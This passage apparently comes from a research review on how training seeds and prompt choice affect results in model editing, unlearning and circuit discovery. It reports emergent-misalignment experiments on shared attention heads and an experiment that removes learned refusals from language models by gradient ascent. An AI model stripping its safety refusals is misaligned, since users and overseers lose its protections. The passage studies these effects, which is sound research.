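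In the same experiments, separately fine-tuned copies shared a direction with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 in a null comparison. The copies would be expected to agree if the checkpoint they all came from already contained the direction. They are not independent runs, and a version pretrained from another seed might respond differently to the same data.

Li and colleagues provide separate evidence that the starting model largely determines the outcome. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activation space. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning began, they could therefore partly predict where misalignment would appear.

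### Swapping attention heads between copies

A shared direction could still arise through different components in each copy. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for common attention heads in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They inserted each head's output from a fine-tuned copy into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations towards that copy's misalignment direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three copies, compared with about 0.001 expected by chance.

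To test whether these heads affect behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model. The table shows the percentage of answers that were coherent but misaligned:

| Fine-tuning data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads from the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
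| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

Next, they swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between copies and measured how strongly the model preferred misaligned responses to aligned ones. A head's output from another copy restored 59% to 119% of the effect of the copy's own output, so the heads seem to function similarly in all three copies.

The tests used only nine prompts, and the response pairs all came from the medical copy. A head's output depends on what earlier layers compute, so replacing it with the original model's output undoes the effects of changes in those layers as well as changes to the head's own weights. The heads may partly be passing on misalignment that arose earlier in the network.

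Swapping outputs directly was possible because the copies inherited the same coordinates and the same heads in the same positions. To swap outputs between models pretrained from different seeds, an experimenter would first have to find the matching head and fit a map for its output, and a mistake in either step could make the swap fail.

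## Unlearning scores and the training seed

Unlike steering and concept erasure, unlearning has an ideal result to measure an edit against, which is a model retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. But retraining also needs a seed, so this standard is a distribution of models rather than a single model.

### A reference that also varies

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, define the goal as retrain equivalence. They compare the predictions of an unlearned model u and a retrained model r on m test inputs:

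d(u, r) = (1/m) Σ ‖pred_u(x) − pred_r(x)‖²

Unlearning succeeds if d is at most some small tolerance ε. Suppose five models, each retrained from a different seed without the withdrawn film reviews, rate a new review's chance of being positive at 0.62, 0.69, 0.71, 0.78 and 0.84. An unlearned model rates it at 0.80. With ε = 0.01, the unlearned model passes against three of the retrained models and fails against the other two. The retrained models with the lowest and highest ratings also fail against each other. A fairer test would require the unlearned model to be no further from the retrained models than they are from one another.

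Many experiments use only one retrained model. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) scored answers to individual questions and compared the distribution of these scores with that of a retrained Llama 2 7B. The KL divergence from the retrained model was 0.016 for their method (95% interval 0.013 to 0.078) and 0.050 for a rival called ULD (0.025 to 0.132). The intervals come from resampling the questions, so they don't include variation between retrained models. If two retrained models typically differed by 0.05, both methods would already be as close to the retrained model as another retrained model would be. Training a second reference model would have tested this.

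### Seventy-five trained models

In image classification, forget accuracy is the share of test images from the forgotten class that the model still classifies correctly. Retain accuracy is the same share for the remaining classes. A model retrained without a whole class should have a forget accuracy near zero. The target forget accuracy is less obvious when only part of a class is forgotten, because a model that learned a vehicle class from tanks and streetcars may still classify some rockets correctly without ever having seen one.

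Lanyon and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, with 75 training seeds and ran each unlearning method on every trained model with ten unlearning seeds, which gave 750 unlearned models per method for each forgotten class. The 15 forgotten classes were five from CIFAR-100, five from CIFAR-20, and five sub-classes within CIFAR-20. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photos in 100 classes, and CIFAR-20 groups the same photos into 20 broader classes.

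The study tested five unlearning methods. Random Labels gives the images to be forgotten random wrong labels and continues training. UNSIR trains on some retained images and on noise designed to damage the forgotten class. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the forgotten images and the original model on the rest. SSD shrinks weights that matter much more for the forgotten data than for the retained data, and LFSSD is a variant of SSD.

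The variance of a score has two parts. The training part is the variance between trained models in their average score over unlearning seeds. The unlearning part is the average variance between unlearning runs on the same trained model. The two add up to the total variance. The table gives both parts for forget accuracy, in squared percentage points and averaged over the forgotten classes:

| Method | Whole class: training | Whole class: unlearning | Sub-class: training | Sub-class: unlearning |
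|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, original code | 0.1 | 0.03 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| SSD, corrected code | 455.2 | 0 | 295.1 | 0 |
| LFSSD, original code | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| LFSSD, corrected code | 0 | 0 | 43.6 | 0 |
| Bad Teacher | 2.2 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| UNSIR | 38.6 | 22.9 | 32.2 | 27.7 |
| Random Labels | 0 | 0 | 7.2 | 43.4 |

The corrected SSD is the clearest case of hidden variation. It is deterministic, so ten runs on one trained model give identical scores, but the standard deviation across trained models is about 21 points for a whole class (√455). Someone who tested it on only one model would not see that another training seed could give a very different forget accuracy.

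SSD was designed to be deterministic, but Lanyon and colleagues found a mistake in the published code. The method measures a weight's importance by squaring the gradient for each example and then averaging. The code instead averaged the gradients within each batch before squaring. For two examples with gradients of 1 and −1, the correct importance is 1, but the code returned 0 if they were in the same batch. The result therefore depended on how the unlearning seed shuffled the examples.

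The paper describes the corrected code as more stable across training seeds. This is true of retain accuracy, where the training variance of SSD fell from 120 to 93 for whole classes and from 22.7 to 0.6 for sub-classes, but forget accuracy became far less stable. The experiments with the corrected code kept the settings chosen for the old code, so some of the new variation may come from poor tuning.

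The unlearning seed sometimes causes more variation than the training seed. When Random Labels forgets a sub-class, the unlearning seed affects its scores about six times as much as the training seed does, perhaps because each unlearning seed draws new wrong labels. Bad Teacher's scores on sub-classes also vary more with the unlearning seed. When a whole class is forgotten, the scores of Random Labels and both versions of LFSSD barely vary, most likely because every run ends at or near 0%, which leaves little room for variation.

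Retain accuracy was steadier, with an overall standard deviation of about one point or less for Bad Teacher, UNSIR and Random Labels. The choice of forgotten class also mattered a great deal. UNSIR's training variance of 38.6 is an average over ten whole classes, and the variance has a standard deviation of 48 across those classes, so the training seed probably matters little for some classes and a lot for others.

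The retrained reference models usually varied less than the unlearned ones, so variation in the reference can't explain most of the variation in unlearning scores.

### Why more unlearning seeds don't replace more models

Suppose an experimenter trains I models, runs unlearning J times on each and averages all the scores. The variance of that average is

variance of the average = (training variance + unlearning variance / J) / I

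Every unlearning run on a model starts from the same weights, so averaging over runs reduces only the variance from the unlearning seed. Averaging over trained models also reduces the variance from the training seed. For UNSIR's forget accuracy on whole classes, ten unlearning seeds on one model give a variance of 38.6 + 22.9/10 = 40.9, or a standard error of 6.4 points. One unlearning seed on each of ten models gives a variance of (38.6 + 22.9)/10 = 6.15, or a standard error of 2.5 points. With a single trained model, the standard error can't fall below 6.2 points, no matter how many unlearning seeds are used.

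An experimenter who runs unlearning on only one model can get a much smaller error bar. Ten runs on that model would have a standard deviation of about 4.8 points, which gives a standard error of 1.5. That standard error is correct for the model's own average, but it is about four times too small if the average is used as an estimate for models trained the same way.

Training a new model usually takes much longer than another unlearning run, so it can still make sense to run unlearning more than once per model. Lanyon and colleagues derive the best number of runs:

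J = √[(unlearning variance / training variance) × (training time / unlearning time)], rounded up

The rest of the budget determines how many models the experimenter can train. For a deterministic method, the unlearning variance is zero, so one run per model is enough.

Training one of their classifiers for UNSIR took about 995 seconds on average. An unlearning run took 25 seconds, plus 180 to measure the result. With these times and the variances above, the formula gives J = 2. Here is what a budget of 10,000 seconds could buy:

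| Unlearning runs per model | Trained models | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 3 | 3.7 |
| 43 | 1 | 6.3 |

One, two or three runs per model work almost equally well, so an experimenter doesn't need to know the variances precisely to choose a sensible J. Putting the whole budget into one model more than doubles the error.

The number of models needed rises quickly with the precision required. Lanyon and colleagues calculate that estimating UNSIR's average forget accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes 184 trained models on average, with three unlearning runs each. The corrected SSD needs 1,749, while Random Labels needs one. For a margin of five points, the same formula gives about eight models for UNSIR. These calculations assume that the averages are normally distributed, which is doubtful for accuracies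 close to 0% or 100%.

### Ranking and language models

Lanyon and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on search ranking. Ten simulated clients jointly trained a model to rank documents, and the unlearning methods then had to remove the influence of malicious clients. Ranking quality varied much more across ten training seeds, with one unlearning seed each, than across ten unlearning seeds on one trained model. This held for all three models of how users click on search results.

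Their language-model test used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on it with five training seeds, then tried to remove 1% of the questions using one unlearning seed per model. All five models started from the same pretrained checkpoint, so the training seeds affected only fine-tuning, and the experiment provides no evidence about pretraining seeds. Fine-tuning took only about ten minutes per model, so repeating it is practical even when repeating pretraining is not.

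The two scores are model utility and forget quality. Model utility combines several measures of performance on retained material. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's answers to the forgotten questions with those of a model that never learned them. A high p-value means the test found no clear difference. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the forgotten answers less likely. For this and some other methods, results from different seeds covered nearly the whole possible range.

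Forget quality is a p-value, so its spread is weaker evidence than it looks. When two independent samples come from the same distribution, a p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so even perfect unlearning could give widely scattered values. The spread in model utility doesn't have this problem. But with only one unlearning run per model, the experiment can't separate the effect of the fine-tuning seed from that of the unlearning seed.

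### When the order of training matters

Two models can also differ because they learned the same data in different orders. Yu and colleagues prove that this difference can make retrain equivalence impossible for local unlearning methods, which use only gradients computed on the data to be forgotten.

The proof concerns linear regression with more weights than training examples. One model learns dataset A and then B, and another learns B and then A. In each stage, a penalty keeps the weights close to their previous values, so the two models almost always end up with different weights. Both then unlearn the same data by gradient ascent on the squared error. If Δ₀ is the difference between their weights before unlearning, the difference after t steps is

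Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀

where I is the identity matrix and M depends only on the step size and the inputs of the forgotten examples. Each step enlarges the difference in the directions that those inputs span. The models' predictions therefore move apart exponentially, and eventually at most one of them can be close to any given retrained model.

A model with one weight shows the effect. Let the forgotten example have input 1 and correct output 1, and let the two models predict 0.9 and 1.1. With a step size of 0.05, each unlearning step multiplies the error by 1.1, so after 20 steps the predictions are 0.33 and 1.67. Both models have "forgotten" the answer, but they moved in opposite directions because they started on opposite sides of it.

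The equation holds for any two sets of weights, whatever caused the difference between them. Two models trained with different seeds would move apart in the same way if they differ in the directions that matter. In a deep network the equation is at best approximate, because M changes with the weights.

To test language models, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models in four stages. Three stages taught instruction following, facts about TOFU's invented authors and school mathematics, always in that order. The remaining stage, whose position varied, taught the model to refuse unsafe requests. Yu and colleagues then unlearned the refusals. This design avoids a possible objection to the theorem, that models with different histories might need different retrained references. Without the refusal stage, all four histories are the same, so their retrained references differ only in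 the seed.

The table shows how far the average log-probability of refusals fell after one pass of gradient ascent over the refusal data, depending on when the model had learned to refuse:

| Model | Learned first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.9 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 2.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.3 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 0.5 |
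| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | −0.9 |

Refusals were hardest to remove when the model had learned them last. This also held for most results with two other local methods, bringing the total to 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. The order of learning also affected the side effects. In Qwen2.5 14B, the effect of gradient ascent on accuracy on mathematics problems ranged from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 23.

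For two of the Llama models, fine-tuned copies that made almost identical predictions before unlearning diverged once unlearning began. This is the clearest link to underspecification, because the experimenter could not have predicted the difference from the models' scores.

Training order can also affect whether a model forgets more than the targeted wording. Yu and colleagues taught Llama 3.2 3B two differently worded harmful answers and a refusal for each of 40 unsafe prompts, using all six possible orders, and then made it unlearn one of the harmful answers. In four orders, only the targeted wording became less likely. In the two orders where the model had learned the targeted wording first, the other harmful answer also became less likely. Testing only the targeted wording would not have shown this difference.

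Most of these results come from one run per order. As a check, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 1.5B with four seeds. The 95% confidence intervals were narrow for the first few steps and then widened, which is consistent with unlearning amplifying small initial differences. It is unclear whether the seeds changed the fine-tuning as well as the unlearning.

The impossibility result does not cover methods that also use the retained data. The methods in the image experiments do use it, so the result can't explain the variation between those classifiers. It also doesn't rule out a method that takes the model's training history into account.

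### Small deviations over three seeds

Several papers from 2026 report that unlearning results hardly change between seeds. Most of them varied the unlearning seed and kept the trained model fixed.

Garber and Tirer (2026), in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, made two language models that write by filling in masked words unlearn TOFU authors. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tries to stop models from reporting absent objects because of the background, such as a boat wherever there is water. Cong and colleagues leave the original model unchanged and correct its predictions using the outputs of two small assistant models that they train. Their three "training seeds" appear to control the assistants, so they are unlearning seeds in this report's terms.

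*Unmerge* (2026) varied the training seed. In one setting, each seed gave different starting weights to both the model to be edited and the retrained reference. In the other, every run started from the same pretrained checkpoint and used the same retrained reference.

| Source | What the three seeds changed | What stayed fixed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garber and Tirer | Unlearning and text generation | Fine-tuned model | 0.000–0.018 (text overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1) |
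| *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* | Unlearning | Released model and data subset | 0.07–0.64 percentage points |
| Cong and colleagues | Apparently the assistants | Original model | At most 0.010 (combined score from 0 to 1) |
| *Unmerge*, new starting weights | Trained model and retrained reference | Data order and image alterations | 0.008–0.037 across the main methods |
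| *Unmerge*, pretrained checkpoint | Fine-tuning and unlearning | Checkpoint and retrained reference | 0.003–0.015 for three of the methods |

Results from a fixed model are good evidence about that model. In the experiment on background cues, the original LLaVA 1.6 7B scored 59.7% on one benchmark, and the three unlearned versions averaged 78.3% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The 18.6-point gain is too large to come from the unlearning seed, but it might be different if someone trained LLaVA again.

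Garber and Tirer conclude that their results are a property of the method and not of "any single training draw". This conclusion is too broad, because all three runs for each model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. One of their standard deviations is also zero, probably for the same reason as the Random Labels result. After unlearning, the model Dream 7B gave an empty answer to 99% of the forgotten questions, so its overlap with the correct answers could hardly go lower.

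Their comparison with an earlier method is more convincing. In LLaDA 8B, overlap on retained questions averaged 0.794 with a standard deviation of 0.008, compared with 0.467 for the earlier method. They ran the earlier method with only one seed, but its score would have to vary greatly from seed to seed to close that gap.

Small leads are less secure. Cong and colleagues report combined scores only 0.02 to 0.04 above the best competing method in five of the six settings in their main comparison. If both methods have a standard deviation of 0.010, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.014, so unlearning seeds alone could produce a lead of 0.02 fairly often. Variation between fine-tuned models could widen the spread further.

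Starting every method from the same checkpoint makes a comparison fairer, but it doesn't show that the ranking would hold on another checkpoint. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) uses this design. On one TOFU task, its method reduced the leakage of forgotten facts by 46 points more than a version that ignored related training examples. A new fine-tuning seed could change a lead that large but is unlikely to reverse it.

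The *Unmerge* results are the most directly relevant to the training seed. With new starting weights, the proposed methods had standard deviations of 0.008 to 0.021, compared with 0.036 to 0.037 for the rival methods Random Label and SalUn. On average, the proposed methods also kept their ranking relative to these rivals. When all runs used the same pretrained checkpoint and reference, SalUn's standard deviation fell to 0.003. Some of its variation with new starting weights may therefore have come from the trained models or the reference, although the two settings also differ in other ways.

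Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about half the estimate to six times it, so an estimate of 0.02 is compatible with a true value of 0.12. *Unmerge* reports standard deviations 1.7 to 4.5 times smaller than those of the two rivals, but with three runs each, a standard two-sided test would need a ratio above 6 to establish a difference. The stable ranking is better supported than the claim that the new methods vary less. Judging by the pretraining experiments described earlier, keeping the data order fixed probably hid little of the variation.

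## Testing an edit on many training runs

Sellam and colleagues applied the same intervention to 25 BERT models, each pretrained from a different seed, and measured its effect on each one. Most papers on erasure and steering don't include this kind of experiment.

### One intervention on 25 models

The intervention was counterfactual data augmentation, which is meant to weaken the link between gender and other words by changing the training text. A program randomly swaps gendered pronouns, so "the doctor said he was late" may become "the doctor said she was late". Sellam and colleagues trained each finished BERT on such text for another 50,000 steps, 2.5% of its original two million. The same design would suit an eraser or a steering vector, since those also start from a finished model, although an eraser does not change the weights through training.

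To measure bias, they used the pronoun task described earlier. They trained a small classifier on the output of each BERT and kept BERT's weights fixed. The test had 720 template sentences about 60 occupations, and the bias score was again a correlation with US employment statistics. They repeated this with five classifier seeds per BERT.

Accuracy stayed near 62.6% across pretraining seeds. The bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before the extra training and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it. Its average fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), while accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point (p = 0.210).

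The average effect is well supported, but one run would have been a poor guide to its size. The correlation fell in most but not all runs, and a run that starts at 0.1 has little room to improve. Comparing an edited model from one seed with an unedited model from another could even suggest that the edit raised the correlation, since some edited models scored 0.4 and some unedited ones 0.1. The experiment also lacks a control in which the models train for 50,000 more steps on unswapped text. That small amount of extra training seems unlikely to explain a fall of more than a third, but the control would have shown whether it did.

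### The Multi-Bootstrap step by step

The average would have been different with another 25 seeds or another 60 occupations. The Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues introduced with these models, estimates how different by resampling the seeds and test examples already at hand:

1. Test every run on every example, with and without the edit. If a run has several fine-tuning seeds, average over them.
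2. Draw as many runs as there are in the experiment, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Draw the test examples in the same way.
3. Score each drawn run on the drawn examples, with and without the edit, and average the differences.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Sellam and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions.
5. Sort the resulting differences. The middle 95% give an approximate confidence interval, and the share with the wrong sign is the p-value for the claim that the edit helps.

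In step 3, the edited and unedited versions of a run stay together. Three invented runs show why this matters:

| Run | Bias before | Bias after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

If a paired draw includes run 1 once and run 3 twice, the average change is −0.17. Every paired draw gives an average change from −0.20 to −0.10. With separate draws, the "before" scores might come from runs 1, 1 and 2 and the "after" scores from runs 2, 3 and 3, giving an apparent increase of 0.08. The standard error of the average change is 0.03 with pairs and 0.14 without them.

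In the same example, every paired draw shows a fall in bias, so the method gives a p-value of zero. But an edit that was equally likely to raise or lower the bias in each run would still lower it in all three runs one time in eight. Sellam and colleagues prove that the method works when there are many seeds and many examples, but this example has only three seeds. Their proof also assumes that the score is an average over examples, which a correlation is not, though they expect the method to work for such scores too.

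### Why runs and examples both need resampling

Sellam and colleagues also pretrained 25 new models from scratch on the swapped text. Their bias correlation averaged 0.192, compared with 0.256 in this analysis for the models that had only the extra training. The new models have no partners among the old ones, so the runs had to be drawn separately. The p-value depended heavily on what else was resampled:

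| Resampled | Difference | p-value | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs only | −0.070 | 0.005 | Would new runs differ on these 60 occupations? |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 | Would these runs differ on new occupations? |
| Both | −0.064 | 0.132 | Would new runs differ on new occupations? |

Someone who resampled only the runs would have reported a clear benefit from pretraining on swapped text. A claim about the training procedure should be based on the last row, where the evidence of a benefit is weak, though this doesn't show that the two procedures are equally good. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of swapping, because the models trained from scratch had to guess 20 hidden words per sequence, while the original BERT runs had to guess 80.

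If the resampled differences are roughly normal, the p-values imply standard errors of about 0.03 from the runs, 0.04 from the occupations and 0.06 from both. The 60 occupations therefore limited precision more than the 25 runs did, so doubling the occupations would have improved it more than doubling the runs, with a tiny fraction of the compute.

### Variation that more training runs leave out

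Prompts also matter before an edit, when experimenters use them to decide what to edit. Research on circuit discovery has measured this most directly. A circuit is a set of edges, or connections between a model's components, that together produce a behaviour, such as choosing "is" over "are" after a singular noun. To score an edge, experimenters replace the signal it carries with the signal from a contrasting prompt and measure how much the output changes. They average the scores over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges. Large models have too many edges to test one by one, so most methods estimate the scores from gradients.

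Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated this process on three fixed models, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Resampling the prompts with replacement gave an average overlap of 0.561, so two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. Overlap was 0.790 with newly generated prompts and 0.799 with reworded ones. Resampling with replacement leaves out about a third of the prompts each time, which may be why it gave the lowest overlap.

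Part of the instability comes from the models themselves. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often close to half the mean. For the gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean. The experimenter's settings also mattered. On one task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, two settings gave circuits of six and nine edges that shared only one edge, an overlap of 0.071.

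Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They add that instability doesn't rule out a unique circuit, because better estimates or more prompts might remove some of the instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) support this in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They scored edges more carefully, and circuits from different samples of prompts then overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

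Rewording was a bigger problem in their experiments. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared the circuits. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the two. The 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for reworded prompts is not directly comparable, because they did not reword the subject–verb task and they averaged scores over many prompts before choosing a circuit, which can hide differences between the circuits that individual prompts use.

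An edit may work only on the phrasings used to build it. In one case, Wu and colleagues tested a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs on a differently worded prompt, and the model favoured singular verbs instead. They argue that it may not be possible to find a complete circuit for a task, because nobody can test every template. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls this impossible, but experiments on a few simple tasks can't show that.

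Other results suggest that the problem varies by task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task often fail on another. The median overlap was 0.45 between circuits that failed in both directions and 0.54 between those that worked in both, so overlap is a weak guide to whether a circuit will transfer. By contrast, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things, across three seeds and different sets of prompts.

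An edit can also be steadier than the circuit behind it. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds steering vectors by averaging the directions of the SAE features in a circuit. With two different samples of examples on Gemma 2 2B, it reports these results:

| | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits' edges | 0.765 | 0.579 |
| Cosine similarity of steering vectors | 0.898 | 0.969 |
| Reduction in the behaviour (± standard deviation) | 0.175 ± 0.011 | 0.073 ± 0.003 |

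The less stable circuit gave the more stable vector. Two samples are very few, but this is a good reason to measure the edit's stability directly instead of inferring it from the circuit.

Some apparent instability comes only from how experimenters calculate a score. A common measure divides the effect a circuit reproduces by the effect in the full model. If the full model's effect on one prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.03, the ratio is 3, which looks like a serious failure although the gap is only 0.02. Wu and colleagues found that most extreme scores arose this way. Reporting an edit's effect as a percentage of a small baseline has the same problem, so it helps to give the absolute change as well.

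All these experiments used finished models, so they do not measure variation between pretraining seeds. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how models develop during training, notes that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small typically don't know whether it exists in another seed. Adding training runs also doesn't remove the variation between prompts. If an experimenter tests an edit on 25 runs but builds it from the same narrow set of prompts each time, the results can agree closely even if the edit fails on other phrasings. A better design draws new prompts for each run and tests every run on wordings not used to build the edit.

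### Matching the claim to the test

How much of this testing an experimenter needs depends on what they want to claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into three levels taken from Judea Pearl's work on causation. The lowest level concerns association, such as whether activations predict that a model will refuse a request. The next concerns intervention, such as whether changing those activations changes how often it refuses. The highest concerns counterfactuals, such as what the model would have done on one particular prompt if its activations had been different. Evidence from one level does not establish a claim at a higher one.

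Even evidence from the right level may fit several explanations. For example, different vectors can steer the same behaviour. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing whether a steering vector works on other kinds of text and leaves other concepts unchanged before treating it as the model's own representation of a concept.

They don't set out how many training runs each claim needs, but their approach extends naturally to seeds. They ask whether an effect found in one setting carries over to another, and a new pretraining run is another setting. For the sentiment example, this gives:

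| Claim | Test | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment is readable from this layer of this model | Train a classifier and test it on new reviews | One |
| Ablating this direction makes this model worse at judging reviews | Ablate it and compare with random directions, on new reviews and phrasings | One |
| The method works on models trained this way | Refit the edit on each run and analyse the paired differences | Several |
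| This vector works in other models trained this way | Apply it unchanged to runs that played no part in building it | Several |
| Models trained this way represent sentiment along one direction | Check that the same structure recurs, and that other directions or a larger subspace don't explain the results better | Several |

The counterfactual level is more contentious. Joshi and colleagues say that replacing an activation does not establish what would have happened on a given prompt, because that requires a causal model of everything held fixed. Méloux and colleagues treat a component's effect on one prompt as exactly computable. They seem to be asking different questions. With sampling switched off, an experimenter can determine what an ablation does to a prompt's output by running the prompt with and without it. But this comparison doesn't show what the model would have produced without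 any concept of sentiment, because the ablated direction may carry other information too.

Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the experiments had shown. This estimate is rough because language models did most of the classification, and the study counted verbs such as "encodes" as strong claims, although some authors may have meant something weaker. Different wording could solve much of the problem, such as "a direction that changes sentiment" instead of "the sentiment direction".

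### When repeated pretraining costs too much

One objection is that pretraining a large language model 25 times to test an edit is impractical. BERT is tiny by current standards, yet each run took about 1,728 hours of computing on Google's TPU chips, or about 43,000 hours for all 25. Trott replies that a question can matter even if it is hard to investigate, and that researchers can already use public models such as the Pythia seeds.

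Such collections of smaller models are useful for testing whether a method is fragile. If an editing method fails on three of ten small Pythia runs, the failures need to be explained before anyone relies on the method elsewhere. Experiments on small models can also show whether adding runs or adding prompts would improve precision more. They can't establish how much results vary in a model hundreds of times larger, because separate runs at that size may agree more closely or may have developed mechanisms that small models lack.

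A few runs can establish the direction of an effect, but they provide little information about rare failures. If an edit were equally likely to help or harm, the chance that all five of five runs would improve is 1/32, or about 3%. But after five successes in five runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 45%. After 25 successes in 25 runs, it is still 11%.

Repeated fine-tuning is another practical substitute. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B several times with different seeds, each time for 29 steps on example answers. Using an SAE trained on the original model, they listed the 10,000 strongest links between features that were active together and measured how much this list changed. On a scale where 1 means no links in common, the fine-tuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 away from the original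 and 0.034 to 0.038 away from each other. Someone who compared only one fine-tuned model with the original would have attributed the whole change to the training recipe, although rerunning the recipe with a different seed produced differences more than half as large.

The fine-tuned models were all further from the original than from one another, so the recipe had an effect beyond the variation between reruns. The same test was inconclusive for a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, because at 29 steps only one of its four runs was further from the original than the reruns were from each other.

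Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on what such comparisons can establish. They treat the original model as one more run. If fine-tuning changes a model no more than rerunning the recipe does, then with four reruns, each of the five models is equally likely to differ most from the others. The p-value therefore can't go below 1/5, however large the gap, and reaching 0.05 would take 19 reruns. Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. If four runs of each give completely separate ranges, as happened here, the p-value is at most 1/35 by their formula. These limits assume the models are interchangeable, which is only approximately true of the original model because every run started from it.

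Chen and colleagues' experiment also shows that hardware differences can easily be mistaken for a real effect. In an earlier version of the analysis, the number of runs outside the range of rerun differences rose from zero to two to four as the second method trained for longer. When they recalculated everything on one type of GPU, the counts became three, one and three, and they withdrew the claim that the effect grew with training.

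The equivalent experiment for a concept edit would be to fine-tune several copies of a model with different seeds and refit the edit on each. This would show whether the method still works when the fine-tuning seed changes, but not when the pretraining seed changes.

When none of these experiments is possible, an experimenter can still claim that the edit works on the model tested. But this claim gives much less guidance to someone who wants to use the method on a model they trained themselves.

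### Editing one deployed model

A company that edits a single deployed model can reasonably say that other seeds are irrelevant. Trott distinguishes research that describes an individual case from research that seeks general laws, and accepts that the first kind doesn't need to generalise to other models. The company should instead test the edit on new phrasings and rare inputs that involve the concept, check for side effects on other abilities, and run controls such as ablating a random direction.

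The reply covers only the model that the company tested. If the company chose the editing method because of published results on other models, it was relying on a general claim, and its own tests have to confirm the choice. If it later fine-tunes the model, the new version may keep most of the old coordinates, so the existing edit could still work, but the company has to test it again. If it switches to a model from a new pretraining run, it should expect to refit the edit from scratch.
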